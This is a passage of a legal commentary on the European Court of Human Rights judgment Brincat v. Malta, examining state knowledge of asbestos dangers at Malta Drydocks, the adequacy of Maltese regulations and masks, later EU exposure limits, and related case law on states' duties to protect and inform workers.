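### How the judges linked the research to Malta

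What the Maltese government should have known depended partly on whether research published abroad was available in Malta. The workers gave the European Court of Human Rights a 24-page list of publications dating from 1912 to 1997, and said that Maltese medical students had had routine access to most of them since the 1940s. Malta replied that the workers had not proved this, and that information had travelled less easily in those days.

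The judges noted that the list contained hundreds of items from 1930 onwards, many from reputable British medical journals. They did not distinguish publications that appeared before Mr Attard left from later ones, although only the earlier ones could help his family. This was careless but probably made no difference to the outcome, because Doll's and Wagner's papers both appeared in the *British Journal of Industrial Medicine* well before 1970.

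The Court also noted that the Royal University of Malta had modelled its medical course closely on the British one, and that many of its graduates continued their studies in England and Scotland. The judges accepted that information was harder to obtain then than it is today, but found it "inconceivable" that the country's highest medical authorities had no access to any of these sources. Malta had not claimed that anything specific prevented access.

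Access to research shows only that someone could have known. To show that the government *ought* to have known, the Court relied on the legal duties of the Chief Government Medical Officer, who was also Superintendent of Public Health and, under Maltese law, the government's chief adviser on public health. The Court reasoned that the job therefore included keeping up with such research and telling the government about it. The provisions quoted in the judgment do not mention research, but it was reasonable for the Court to infer that part of the duty, because nobody can give useful advice on public health without following what is known about disease.

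The Court also held it against Malta that the government had not produced a signed statement from any medical expert that the country's doctors were unaware of the findings in or around the 1970s. In effect, once the workers had shown that the research existed and that Maltese doctors could probably have learned of it, the government had to provide evidence that the doctors had not. This was fair even after forty years, because the eighteen workers were still alive to give their own account, and some doctors of their generation probably were too.

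The last item was the Pellicano judgment of 1989, which the European Court of Human Rights read as an implicit acknowledgement that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger in the years before Pellicano died in 1979. The Maltese Civil Code gives some support to this reading, though the judges did not spell it out. Under the Code, people are liable for harm only if they were at fault, which normally means they took less care than a prudent person would have. It would have been hard to find the yard at fault over a danger nobody could have recognised.

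Pellicano is weaker evidence for the Attards than for the other workers. It concerned a man who died five years after Mr Attard left, and "the years preceding" a death in 1979 do not necessarily go back to 1970. The defendant represented the yard, not the health authorities. The ruling was also a later assessment of what the yard should have known, so it could not show what any official actually knew at the time. It supported the medical evidence but would hardly have been enough on its own.

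### The role of the ILO texts

Malta pointed out that the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for work, adopted its recommendation and treaty on asbestos only in 1986. If governments, employers and unions from around the world needed until then to agree on minimum standards, it argued, a small country could hardly be blamed for not acting on its own in 1970. Malta had also not ratified the treaty.

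Sychenko treats these texts as one of three "pillars" of the Court's finding, alongside Pellicano and the medical research. On this reading, Malta must have been aware of the problem before 1986 because it belonged to the ILO. The passage gives this reading some support. The judges said that such texts follow long preparatory work, including meetings with representatives of governments, employers and workers from all member countries, and Malta had been a member since January 1965.

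But the Court used the point to answer Malta's argument, not to prove what Malta knew. It observed that economic and commercial interests had slowed acceptance that asbestos was harmful. By 2014 only thirty-five countries had ratified the treaty, and some countries still had not banned asbestos, but this did not mean that the dangers were still unknown. An official text may therefore appear long after the danger it addresses is known. The judges wrote that for the early 1970s they "must rely on other factors", and turned to the medical research.

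The Court never said that Malta had attended a preparatory meeting, or when preparations for the 1986 texts had begun. They would have had to begin at least twelve years before adoption to support the Attards' claim. A recommendation and a treaty on substances that cause cancer at work, both adopted by the ILO in 1974, would have been better evidence. The Court listed both among the relevant international standards but did not mention them when it discussed what Malta knew. However, they dealt with carcinogens in general and were adopted only in the year Mr Attard left.

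The difference matters for hazards that no treaty covers. If the Court's finding depended on the ILO texts, a later claimant might need to point to a similar international process. If the texts only answered a defence, as the order of the reasoning suggests, research and a responsible official may be enough to show that a state ought to have known of the hazard. A government that waits for international agreement before acting therefore risks being held liable.

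### Hindsight and *O'Keeffe v. Ireland*

Health officials in 1970 had to choose among warnings about many substances with limited staff and money, and they did not know how the history of asbestos would turn out, as judges in 2014 did. It is easy in hindsight to pick out the papers that proved correct from among hundreds. Even Britain, where much of the research took place, responded slowly. Its updated asbestos regulations of 1969 did not address cancer or the people who used asbestos products outside factories, and it did not ban all forms of the material until the end of the 1990s.

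To avoid hindsight, the Court asks what a state should have known at the time. For this it cited *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), which its Grand Chamber had decided six months earlier, with five of the seven *Brincat* judges sitting. A teacher had sexually abused Louise O'Keeffe at an Irish primary school in 1973, and she argued that the state should have had a system to protect pupils. The Grand Chamber said that it had to judge Ireland by the facts and standards of 1973 and disregard what society has since learned about abuse in schools.

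The Court nevertheless found against Ireland by eleven votes to six, without requiring proof that any official knew about this teacher. In several earlier abuse cases, it had asked whether the authorities should have recognised a danger to a particular victim from a particular offender. In *O'Keeffe* it was enough that Ireland must have known about sexual crime against children in general, because the state had been prosecuting such crimes at a significant rate.

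In *Brincat*, too, it was enough to show that the government should have known asbestos was dangerous, without showing that any official knew the men at the yard were breathing dangerous amounts of dust. But while Irish courts and prosecutors had produced the information that counted against Ireland, most of the information that counted against Malta had been published by foreign researchers. The Court linked this research to the government through the medical officer's duty to advise.

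Six judges dissented in *O'Keeffe*, including Peter Charleton, who described the case as a negligence claim against Ireland, the kind of dispute that national courts usually decide. Two judges who signed the joint dissent, Boštjan Zupančič and Vincent De Gaetano, later joined the unanimous judgment in *Brincat*. They did not explain why they saw the two cases differently. One possible reason is that Malta owned the yard, while Ireland had left others to run its schools.

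In *Fault, Knowledge and Risk within the Framework of Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues that what a state "ought to have known" is partly a value judgment. On this view, the Court cannot separate that judgment from the burden it would place on the state or from how closely the state's inaction was connected with the harm. If so, historical evidence alone cannot settle the question. The facts in *Brincat* favoured the workers on both points. Reading medical journals is a small burden for a government, and the state had run the yard where the men breathed the dust.

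The objection that the Court relied on hindsight weakens its reasoning more than its result. The judges counted publications without examining them, and they did not discuss the studies and editorials that had played down the danger. A government could fairly complain that almost any hazard will have many publications about it after forty years. But the most important findings on asbestosis, lung cancer and mesothelioma had all been published by the mid-1960s, so a more careful examination would probably have led to the same date.

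Long delays between exposure and illness also weaken the case for giving governments more time. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers prove that working conditions caused a disease, those conditions are decades old, and an employer can say that the workplace has since become safer. Montague Murray offered this kind of reassurance in 1906. Nobody can refute such a claim for another twenty to forty years, so a state that waits for proof about present conditions will always act too late for the people now at work.

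### How much agreement is enough, and whose knowledge counts

In *Brincat*, the Court did not say when a warning becomes strong enough to bind a state. It would presumably not have blamed a government for failing to act on Deane's remarks in 1898. Malta in 1970 was an easy case by comparison, because forty years had passed since Merewether and Price, and most experts had accepted the link with mesothelioma for about six. The years in between are harder to judge. In 1956, for example, a government could have read Doll's study of 113 men but had little reason to suspect mesothelioma. The judges avoided ruling on those years by choosing the words "at least".

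The Court also treated the dangers of asbestos together. A government that knew only about asbestosis would still have had good reason to control the dust, which would also have reduced the risk of cancer. So with asbestos, it hardly matters whether a state must foresee the exact disease. It would matter more if the later, unexpected harm required a different precaution from the one already known.

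In *Cannavacciuolo* the Court treated investigating the danger as part of the duty to protect, so a government with serious grounds for suspicion may have to investigate before scientists agree. But the Italian authorities had known about the dumping for years, so the case gives little guidance on how much suspicion is enough.

It is also unclear whose knowledge counts as the state's. In *Brincat* the Court relied on the knowledge of a senior official who had a legal duty to advise. It did not say whether the knowledge of a junior doctor in a public hospital or a manager at the yard would have been enough. The answer mattered little in this case because the government controlled both the health department and the employer.

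A private employer may know about risks from research that has not been published. Gee and Greenberg report that the asbestos manufacturer Turner Brothers asked Doll to carry out his study, and that its directors then tried to suppress the results. Had they succeeded, the company would have known of the cancer risk while the medical officer in Valletta could not have read about it. In *Brincat*, the Court relied on published research and did not address what a state ought to know about findings that a company keeps to itself.

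*O'Keeffe* suggests part of an answer. In 1971, the parent of another pupil complained about the teacher to the school's manager, who did not pass the complaint on to the authorities (Kilkelly, 2014). The Grand Chamber held that Ireland should have had effective means of detecting and reporting abuse, though it did not treat the manager's knowledge as Ireland's own. By the same logic, a state that knows an industry is dangerous might breach the Convention by never requiring companies to report what they discover. The argument is weaker for adult workers, because the Grand Chamber relied on the special duty to protect young children at school, and Ireland already had its own evidence of the general danger.

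## What Malta had to do to protect the workers

Malta ought to have known about the danger from about 1970, so it had a duty to act for most of the eighteen men's careers. In its defence, Malta cited the laws it had passed, the masks it had handed out, an allowance for working with asbestos, and an operation in the late 1990s to remove the material from ships. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the first three arguments and did not discuss the fourth.

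### Maltese rules from 1953 to 2006

| Date | Rules | What they did about asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| 1953 | Dock Safety Regulations | Nothing; they did not mention asbestos or any other cause of cancer |
| 9 February 1987 | Work Places (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations | Set general duties on toxic materials, without naming asbestos |
| 1987 | Factories (Health, Safety and Welfare) Regulations 1986 | Told employers to take practicable steps to protect workers and to find out about hazards |
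| 1994 | Customs rules | Banned imports of asbestos fibres |
| 28 June 2002 | Regulations on environmental pollution by asbestos | Controlled pollution, following a European directive of 1987 |
| 2003 | Regulations on carcinogens at work and on asbestos at work | Set the first rules made specifically to protect workers from asbestos |
| 15 December 2006 | New regulations on asbestos at work | Set a dust limit and detailed duties for employers |

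Malta's own list of its laws left out the 2003 asbestos regulations and gave only those of 2006, but the Court counted both.

The dock regulations covered workplaces like the yard, and Malta amended them in 1977, 1991 and 1999 without adding anything about asbestos. The 1991 amendment came two years after a Maltese court held the yard responsible for Paul Pellicano's death. Each amendment was an obvious chance to deal with the danger, though the judges listed the dates without comment.

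Malta could have modelled such rules on the directive on protecting workers from asbestos that the European Community, the forerunner of the EU, adopted in 1983. The directive became binding on Malta only when the country joined the EU in 2004, but nothing prevented Malta from copying it sooner. Malta's 2002 pollution rules, for example, already followed a European directive.

### Why the 1987 regulations were not enough

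Malta presented the Work Places Regulations of 1987 as its first legal response to asbestos. The judges found this hard to accept, because the regulations did not mention asbestos.

The text of the regulations gives another reason to doubt that asbestos prompted them, though the Court did not mention it. Regulation 17 required employers to replace harmful substances with safer ones where they reasonably could, and then listed particular cases, but asbestos was not among them. The list covered sandstone grinding wheels, benzene, lead paint, sand-blasting, polychlorinated biphenyls (a group of toxic industrial chemicals) and the white phosphorus once used in matches.

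The Court nevertheless assumed, in Malta's favour, that asbestos counted as a toxic material under the regulations, and asked whether anyone had applied them at the yard.

Regulation 16 prohibited employers from using a toxic material without approval from the Superintendent of Public Health, whose job, in the Court's view, included following research on asbestos and advising the government about it. Malta did not say whether the yard had asked for approval, whether the Superintendent had given it, or why. Either way, the men had gone on working with asbestos.

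Regulation 18 dealt with testing the air for harmful dust and fibres. Malta did not show that anyone had ever tested the air where the applicants worked. The judges simplified the regulation slightly by describing testing as a duty of the employer. Employers had to arrange periodic tests when the health authorities considered them necessary, and nobody was to work where there was reason to suspect that the air was dangerous until someone had tested it. If Malta had argued that the authorities never asked for periodic tests, it would have been admitting that they knew about asbestos and did not think tests were necessary.

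The yard's liquidation does not explain these gaps, because the government should have had its own records of any approvals or periodic tests. A public official gave approvals under regulation 16, and the health authorities decided when periodic tests were needed.

The Court also said that, apart from regulations 16 and 18, the 1987 rules contained no practical measures that could have protected the workers. This overlooks regulation 17, which set a general duty to replace harmful substances. That duty could not have dealt with asbestos already built into ships, but the yard also insulated repaired machines with asbestos from its own store-rooms, and an inspector could have asked why it did not use something safer. There is no sign that anyone enforced this duty either, so the Court's omission does not help Malta.

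The record-keeping rules were poorly suited to a disease that takes decades to appear. Employers had to keep a register of accidents and industrial diseases for only two years after the last entry, so a worker who became ill thirty years later might find no record of what had happened to his colleagues.

### Laws that came at the end of the workers' careers

Malta admitted that it knew of the danger by the mid-1980s, but it passed its first detailed asbestos laws only in 2002 and 2003. The judges considered this delay of about fifteen years far too long. By the time the laws passed, the applicants had left the yard or were about to leave, so the new rules could do little for them.

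The delay is even longer if counted from the date when Malta ought to have known of the danger. On that basis, a man who worked at the yard from 1970 to 2000 spent seventeen years without any law addressing it and another thirteen under general rules that nobody seems to have enforced.

The Court did not assess two measures from the 1990s that might have helped Malta's case. One was the 1994 ban on importing asbestos fibres, which could have stopped the yard from restocking its store-rooms. But the workers said that ships containing asbestos kept coming in for repair until the end of the century, and breaking up old insulation was among the dustiest parts of the job.

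Malta also cited its operation to remove asbestos from ships in the late 1990s, which it described as sophisticated. The Court wrote that the only practical measure the state appeared to have taken as an employer was to distribute masks. That was unfair to Malta, because removing asbestos is also a practical measure. The Court should at least have explained why it did not count.

The asbestos removal operation probably would not have changed the result. It came near the end of the applicants' careers, and Malta did not say which ships it covered or how the people who did the work were protected. Stripping out asbestos can release large amounts of dust. The workers also said that some asbestos was still at the site, walled up in a disused tunnel.

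### Why the masks did not count

Malta said the masks were like those worn by people who worked with volatile materials. It accepted that they were not as good as modern equipment but considered them adequate for the time. It also argued that the workers had not proved that anything better was available.

The judges saw examples of the masks, which appeared to be disposable. Malta could not say when or how often it had distributed them, or whether each worker had received more than one. The Court also relied on the experts in the Pellicano case, who had found the masks to be of "inadequate quality". Those experts had judged the yard's precautions by the scientific knowledge of the time, so they had found the masks inadequate even by the standards of their day.

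This part of the reasoning has two weaknesses. The experts in *Pellicano* described conditions before the worker's death in 1979, and the Court did not establish that the yard still used the same masks in the 1990s. It may have thought this unnecessary because Malta never claimed to have replaced them with better ones. The Court also said that Malta had taken no positive action before 1987, although the *Pellicano* judgment shows that the yard used masks in the 1970s. It would have been more accurate to say that Malta's measures before 1987 were inadequate.

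Sychenko considers the use of the experts' findings important for later cases about health at work, because it means protective measures have to match scientific knowledge. A government defending the equipment it handed out therefore has to show that people who understood the hazard at the time would have expected it to work.

Even a good mask would have been a weak substitute for controlling the dust. A mask protects only the person wearing it, and only while it fits and stays on, whereas ventilation protects everyone in the room. In 1930, Merewether and Price had recommended suppressing the dust. The *Pellicano* experts criticised the yard's old ventilation system as well as its masks, so the men had little protection of either kind.

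### Hazard pay and consent

Malta told the Court that, once it knew of the danger, employees who chose to work on ships containing asbestos had received an allowance. At one point it said the ship owners had paid this money. It did not say when the payments began, or whether any of the applicants had been entitled to them or received them. The judges gave the argument no weight because it was so vague.

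They also referred to a Maltese ruling that weakened the argument in principle. In *Godfrey Buhagiar v. Malta Shipbuilding Company Limited*, an employee sued the other state-owned yard. The Maltese court held that a worker who agrees to work in a dangerous environment does not accept responsibility for any harm he suffers. If he keeps working after the employer has failed to make the workplace safe, the employer cannot use his consent as a defence. The European judgment dates the ruling to 2001 in one place and 2011 in another.

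Malta had itself cited *Buhagiar* earlier in the case to argue that the workers could have won damages in the ordinary Maltese courts and should have gone there first. This made it awkward for Malta to argue that the men had chosen dangerous work and received extra pay for it.

*Buhagiar* concerns an employer's liability under Maltese civil law, so it does not settle what the Convention requires. As Sychenko points out, the Court never decided whether hazard pay could help a state that gave proper evidence of it. An allowance alone would probably not be enough, because it may persuade people to accept a risk but does not reduce the dust they breathe. An allowance paid specifically for work with asbestos is also evidence that whoever paid it knew the work was dangerous.

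Consent could matter more if a worker had understood the danger and had a realistic alternative. But the Court found that the men at the yard had not received adequate information about the risk, and Malta never explained what other work they could have done.

### What a state has to do

Sychenko concludes from the European Court of Human Rights' criticisms of the Maltese legislation that laws must be well timed, contain practical protective measures and work in practice. The Court itself did not set out a test, and each of these requirements leaves some room for argument.

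The Court set no deadline for action, but it found that four years of inaction in Mr Attard's case breached the right to life. A state that learns of a deadly danger must therefore begin to act in less than four years.

The Court's general principles also require rules to be adapted to the special features of a dangerous activity, and the Court criticised the 1987 regulations for not mentioning asbestos. Yet it went on to consider whether Malta had enforced them, which would have been pointless if the omission alone had made them inadequate. A general rule on toxic materials might therefore be enough if it leads to effective controls on the specific danger. But it is more likely to fail in practice than one that names the substance, because employers and inspectors have to work out for themselves that it applies.

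In paragraph 112 the Court said it could not rule out that "in certain specific circumstances" a state without a suitable law might still meet its obligations through what it does in practice. Malta could have tried to show, for example, that the yard had extracted the dust where workers released it, supplied effective respirators and kept other workers out of the engine room. If these measures had protected the men, the lack of a regulation might not have mattered. The exception is narrow, because the Court still described making laws and setting up an administration to apply them as the primary duty.

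The judges did not say which measures would have been enough, or hold that Malta should have banned asbestos. They also named no measure comparable to the gas-extraction system that the Court said might have prevented the explosion in *Öneryıldız*, the case about the rubbish tip. The judgment is therefore a better guide to what is clearly inadequate than to the minimum a state must do.

The result also depended heavily on what Malta could prove. The government had given so little detail that the Court said at the outset it would decide on the material available. A state that had protected its workers fairly well but kept no records might also have lost.

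### Why the margin of appreciation did not save Malta

The Court did not let Malta rely on its freedom to choose its own methods, and the only reason it gave was the seriousness of the danger. The principles it had quoted earlier help explain this conclusion. Under them, the Court considers whether the authorities followed their own law, how they reached their decisions and whether they carried out suitable studies. It also considers how complex the problem is, where the danger comes from and how far the state can reduce it.

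Almost all of these factors counted against Malta. It could not show that anyone had complied with the 1987 regulations. The judges found no sign of a study of asbestos at the yard, so they had no reasoned decision to defer to. The state itself ran the industrial process that caused the danger, and researchers had known for decades that controlling the dust reduced that danger.

The margin of appreciation lets a state choose between methods of protecting workers, but it does not let a state do almost nothing. Malta had relied on poor masks and unenforced rules. If it had instead decided in 1975 to spend its limited money on ventilation in the workshops and good respirators on board the ships, where ventilation was harder to install, an international court would have had little reason to insist on a different combination.

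A state can also argue that better protection would cost too much. The judgment does not record Malta making this argument, although the yard depended on subsidies for most of its history and strict rules might have driven some ships to cheaper ports. The argument would have deserved an answer, because the Court does not require a state to take on a disproportionate burden. But Malta would have needed figures to support it, and could hardly have used it to explain why the yard could not at least provide better masks.

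### What Maltese and EU law require now

The Government of Malta's *Protection of Workers from the Risks related to Exposure to Asbestos* (2006) contains much that the earlier rules had left out. Employers must assess the risk and notify the workplace-safety authority before work starts. They must regularly measure the fibres in the air and, where the level is too high, stop work in that area until they have protected the workers. They may rely on breathing equipment only where they cannot reduce the dust enough in other ways, and they must keep its use to a minimum.

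The regulations also deal with the long delay between exposure and illness. A doctor must examine each worker before exposure begins and at least every three years while it continues. Employers must record who worked with asbestos and for how long, and they or the doctors must keep these records for at least forty years after exposure ends. If the business closes, the records must be made available to the authority. The authority also keeps a national register of confirmed cases of asbestosis and mesothelioma, so a future government should find it harder to claim that it knew of only two deaths. Some of these duties do not apply to brief, low-exposure jobs.

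The 2006 regulations set the limit at 0.1 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, averaged over eight hours, which equals 100,000 fibres per cubic metre. At this limit, a worker who breathed ten cubic metres of air during a shift, the volume commonly assumed in workplace medicine, would inhale about a million fibres.

The EU has since cut this limit to a tenth, 0.01 fibres per cubic centimetre, which member states had to adopt by 21 December 2025, according to EU Monitor's *Directive (EU) 2023/2668* (2023). At that level, the worker in the example would inhale about 100,000 fibres per shift. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2668* (2023) says that scientists cannot identify a level of asbestos exposure below which there is no risk. Lawmakers therefore have to decide how much additional risk to accept.

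Laboratories must next change how they count fibres. The optical microscopes now in general use cannot detect the thinnest ones, which are also harmful. The European Parliament's *Protection of workers from asbestos* explains that, from 21 December 2029, member states must use electron microscopy or a method at least as accurate. A country that counts the thinnest fibres may then keep the limit of 0.01, but one that leaves them out must apply 0.002.

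The directive also covers work like that at the yard. Before maintenance begins on an older ship, the employer should find out whether it contains asbestos, record the result and tell the workers who may be exposed. Employers should also prefer to remove all the asbestos where this is feasible and protects workers better than leaving it in place.

The Government of Malta's *Protection of Workers from the Risks related to Exposure to Asbestos* (2025) amended the country's rules on 24 October 2025, presumably to apply the directive. The European Commission did not adopt guidelines to help employers and national authorities until 18 December, three days before the deadline, according to *New EU Guidance*, a notice from Ireland's workplace-safety regulator, the HSA.

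These limits are EU law, so breaching them would not automatically breach the Convention. The Court also could not fairly have applied a 2023 limit to a workshop in 1975. But in a case about working conditions today, the 2023 limit would be good evidence of what governments know about asbestos and what they consider achievable.

Passing stricter laws does not by itself address the Court's criticism that Malta had failed to enforce the rules it already had. In July 2015 Malta reported to the Council of Europe on how it had carried out the judgment. The Council of Europe's *Communication from Malta concerning the case of Brincat and Others against Malta* (2015) shows that Malta relied on the laws passed since 2002, the creation of a workplace-safety authority and the payment of the awards. Malta gave no figures for inspections or air tests. It also overstated the protection in Maltese law when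 it said that the law now prevented shipping companies from exposing employees to asbestos. The 2006 regulations allow some exposure below the limit and make special provision for repair and removal work likely to exceed it.

Malta has still not ratified either of the ILO treaties mentioned in the judgment. The Dutch Treaty Database's page *Convention concerning safety in the use of asbestos*, updated in June 2026, does not list Malta as a party to the 1986 asbestos treaty, Convention 162. The database's page *Convention concerning prevention and control of occupational hazards* does not list it as a party to the 1974 treaty on cancer-causing substances at work, Convention 139.

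The workers argued that the refusal to ratify the asbestos treaty showed how little Malta cared about the danger. Malta answered, correctly, that a treaty it had not ratified could not bind it, but this did not help because the workers' rights came from the European Convention on Human Rights. Ratification would matter less today than it would have in 1986, since EU law already imposes detailed duties on Malta.

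### Whether a private yard would have made a difference

Most of the failings the Court identified in *Brincat* were failures to make or enforce laws, and would have been just as serious if a private company had owned the yard. State ownership mattered more for the masks, which the Court assessed as a measure the state had taken "as the employer".

Because Malta's government owned the yard, it could also have complied by ordering the yard to control the dust, even without any legislation. A government cannot normally run a private company this way, so it depends much more on laws and inspectors to protect the company's workers.

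*Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), a European Court of Human Rights judgment, shows what the right to life requires when a dangerous site is private. In February 1998, ten-year-old Erhan Cevrioğlu and a friend drowned in a water-filled hole on a building site in the Turkish city of Antakya. The hole was 15 metres long, 5 metres wide and 2 metres deep, and it was only 18 metres from the nearest apartment building. Neither the hole nor the site was fenced, although Turkish law required the builder to enclose the whole site with panels about 2 metres high.

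Turkey argued that the owner alone was responsible. The Court agreed that he was primarily to blame but unanimously found that Turkey had breached the right to life. It said the duty to protect life applied to any dangerous activity, "whether public or not", and that safety rules would be "illusory" without adequate inspection.

Turkey could not show that it had a working inspection system. Of the four expert reports in the Turkish proceedings, two put a quarter of the blame on the municipality, which had issued the building permit, and two put none on it. The Turkish courts also disagreed about whether the municipality had neglected its duties. When the European judges asked how Turkey inspected building sites, the government gave them no information, and this counted against the state, as silence about enforcement had in *Brincat*.

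It was enough for the father's case that a proper system would have made someone more likely to find and correct the faults. He did not have to prove that an inspection would have saved his son. The Court accepted that the son might have died anyway and that a civil court might find no causal link. This matters for diseases that appear long after exposure, because it is almost impossible to show that one inspection decades ago would have prevented a cancer.

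The Court said that states have to take reasonable measures but do not have to guarantee that those measures succeed. It was replying to one of the expert reports, which had argued that blaming the municipality would mean holding it liable for every accident on a building site. The Court gave the example of *Pereira Henriques and Others v. Luxembourg*, a case about the demolition of buildings. Luxembourg was not liable because it had an effective system of regulation and could not have been expected to do more to prevent that accident. A government can therefore comply with the Convention even if a private employer breaks the law and someone dies.

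The UK Inquest Law Blog's *More Art 2 Inquests required after public bodies’ regulatory failures* reads *Cevrioğlu* as confirming that the right to life covers poor state oversight of private companies. On that reading, the Attard family would probably have won even if the yard had been private, because Malta had no rules on asbestos when Mr Attard left in 1974. For the later years, the other workers could have argued that the 1987 regulations were worthless without inspections.

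How far *Cevrioğlu* extends to employees is less certain. The Court said that the measures must ensure the safety of construction workers, but it emphasised the danger of building sites to the public, especially children, and said that construction workers are more familiar with the risks. A government could therefore argue that adults at work need less protection from the state. But familiarity is little help against a danger like asbestos, which men at the yard handled for decades without understanding it.

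The municipality had also licensed the Turkish site, so it knew about the work from the start. The Court said it was reasonable to expect a mechanism for inspecting sites "for which it issues permits". It added that some less dangerous activities may not need strict inspection. A state might have a better defence if an industry required no permit and the authorities had little reason to know what was happening in it. That defence would be weak if the state ought to have known the industry was dangerous, because the Convention requires states to regulate the licensing and supervision of dangerous activities.

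## What workers had to be told about the danger

The men at Malta Drydocks could hardly refuse a job, insist on a better mask or ask for regular check-ups without understanding the danger. So in *Brincat*, the European Court of Human Rights looked at what Malta had told them as well as how it had protected them. The Court relied on two related duties. A state must give people access to the information they need to assess risks to their health and lives, which it can often do by answering those who ask. "In certain circumstances" it must also provide that information even if no one asks.

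The Court had developed these duties over the previous sixteen years, in cases brought by people living near a factory, former servicemen and divers.

### Factory neighbours and former servicemen

In *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case, forty residents of Manfredonia, in southern Italy, complained that nobody had told them about the dangers of a chemical factory a kilometre away. An explosion at the factory in 1976 had released several tonnes of a solution containing arsenic and put 150 people in hospital with acute poisoning.

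The company and the authorities held the information the residents needed. A 1988 decree required the mayor and the prefect to tell local people about the hazards, the safety measures and what to do in an accident. The company submitted a safety report in 1989, and the prefect drew up an emergency plan in 1992. The factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994, and in December 1995 the mayor was still waiting for the official conclusions on the safety report.

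The residents relied mainly on Article 10 of the Convention, which protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive information. The Grand Chamber held by eighteen votes to two that Article 10 did not apply. It stops a government from blocking information that someone else wants to pass on, but it did not oblige Italy to collect and distribute information on its own initiative. Six judges in the majority added that Article 10 might impose such a duty in other circumstances.

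The Court then unanimously found a breach of Article 8, because the residents were still waiting for information that would have helped them decide whether to keep living there when fertiliser production ended. In practice, this gave them much of what they had failed to get under Article 10. But Italy had broken its own law and the danger was well documented, so it was unclear what the Court would expect of a state without such a law.

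The European Court of Human Rights decided *McGinley and Egan v. the United Kingdom* less than four months later, in 1998. The two applicants had served in the British forces during nuclear tests at Christmas Island in the Pacific in 1958. On orders, they had lined up in the open with their backs to the explosions. Kenneth McGinley was about 25 miles from five of them, and Edward Egan was on a ship about 60 miles from one. Nobody had measured the two men's exposure, because only about 1,000 people, most of them not servicemen, wore badges that recorded radiation. The government had records of radiation in the area but kept them closed to the public.

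The Court held that a government involved in activities with possible hidden effects on health must give the people who took part an "effective and accessible procedure" for obtaining relevant information. But the two men lost by five votes to four, because they could have asked a pensions tribunal to order disclosure but had not. The majority accepted the government's assurance that national security would not have prevented disclosure. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before they reached the Court, had thought the tribunal would probably have refused.

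Three of the four dissenting judges said that the men had a right to know what might happen to them "without having to ask". The fourth, Judge Pekkanen, found no duty to volunteer that information on these facts, but he drew attention to *LCB v United Kingdom*, decided the same day. In that case, a veteran's daughter who had leukaemia argued that the state should have warned her parents and monitored her health. According to Pekkanen, the European Court of Human Rights had accepted there that a state might arguably have to volunteer a warning if it had reason to believe that someone was in danger of a life-threatening disease.

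Unlike McGinley and Egan, the former soldier in *Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005) had spent years trying to get the records of the gas tests he took part in. The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had breached Article 8 because it had no effective procedure through which he could learn what risks he had run. The court unanimously rejected his claim to the documents under Article 10, according to the case summary *Roche v The United Kingdom*.

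The people in these two British cases wanted information long after they had been exposed, when it could no longer help them avoid the danger.

### The North Sea divers

In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights extended the duty to workers who had not yet taken the risk. The case concerned seven men who had dived for the oil industry in the North Sea during what Norwegians call the pioneer period, from 1965 to 1990. All later received disability pensions.

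A diver's tissues absorb some of the gas he breathes under high pressure. If the pressure then falls too quickly, the gas forms bubbles, which can cause pain or damage the brain and spinal cord. This is decompression sickness, or "the bends". On longer jobs, divers lived for days or weeks in pressurised chambers on a ship or rig, travelled to the seabed in a diving bell and decompressed at the end. The crew used a decompression table to decide how fast to lower the pressure and what gas mixture the divers should breathe.

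Slow decompression costs money because the company has to keep the divers in the chamber longer. An official Norwegian inquiry, the Lossius Commission, found in 2002 that diving contracts had often gone to the company with the fastest decompression tables. The companies treated these tables as trade secrets.

Norway's Labour Inspection Authority was responsible for approving decompression procedures, but in 1972 it did not have the tables for these longer dives. In April 1973 it wrote to the University of Zurich that publishing such tables would remove the commercial reason for secrecy and lead companies to compete more on the skill of their divers and the safety of their equipment. The university replied that the companies also kept their methods secret because they worried about liability.

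When the authority asked how often divers became ill, companies generally answered "very low" or about 5 per cent, while the divers gave quite different answers. Even 5 per cent is a high risk for someone who does the job repeatedly. If each decompression carries that risk independently, the chance of at least one episode in twenty decompressions is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

By 1984 the Petroleum Directorate, which had taken over supervision, had compared most of the decompression tables in use. It told a committee of diving doctors that it found the differences "disturbing". For a dive to 1,000 feet, about 300 metres, the decompression times in the slowest and fastest tables differed by almost a week. The fastest was quicker than a table other companies kept for abandoning a dive in a serious emergency. There was no sign that the directorate had told the divers about these differences.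 Norway did not introduce standard tables until 1991, when it based them on the most cautious ones in the industry.

Norway argued that the divers had volunteered for well-paid work with private companies and that the state was only a regulator. It said each diver could see the table for his own dives and compare it with others when he changed employers. It also pointed out that the earlier cases on individual access, *McGinley* and *Roche*, had concerned information about past exposure.

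The European Court of Human Rights rejected these arguments. Information can prevent harm only if people receive it in time, and the judges saw no reason to exclude risks at work from the duty to inform. A diver who moved between companies might learn something about their decompression tables, but only by chance. Norway should have made sure that the companies were open about their tables, and that divers knew how the tables differed and what worried the regulators. It could have done this when it authorised or inspected dives. The Court held, by five votes to two, that Norway's failure to do so had breached Article 8.

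The Court found that Norway had met its obligations in every other respect. It had regulated and supervised diving responsibly and had paid for research and compensation. A state can therefore breach the Convention by leaving workers uninformed, even if its other safety measures are adequate.

### Why the divers won under Article 8 and not Article 2

Norway argued that Article 2 could not apply because the divers had survived. The Court disagreed, but preferred to examine the secret tables under Article 8. It reasoned that no failing by the state had exposed the seven men to a life-threatening experience, and that the main problem with fast tables was long-term damage to health rather than sudden changes in pressure that could kill. Having found a breach of Article 8, it saw no need to decide whether Norway had also breached Article 2.

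The right to life can still cover harm that develops slowly. Less than eight months later, the Court applied Article 2 to Mr Attard's death from a cancer that took decades to appear.

Judge Nordén, joined by Judge Lorenzen, would have found no breach. He pointed out that even experts in diving medicine had trouble understanding the tables, so divers would have gained little from seeing them. This is a good objection to handing over only the tables, but the majority also wanted the regulators to pass on their concerns. Divers could also have understood that one table was almost a week faster than another without understanding the tables themselves.

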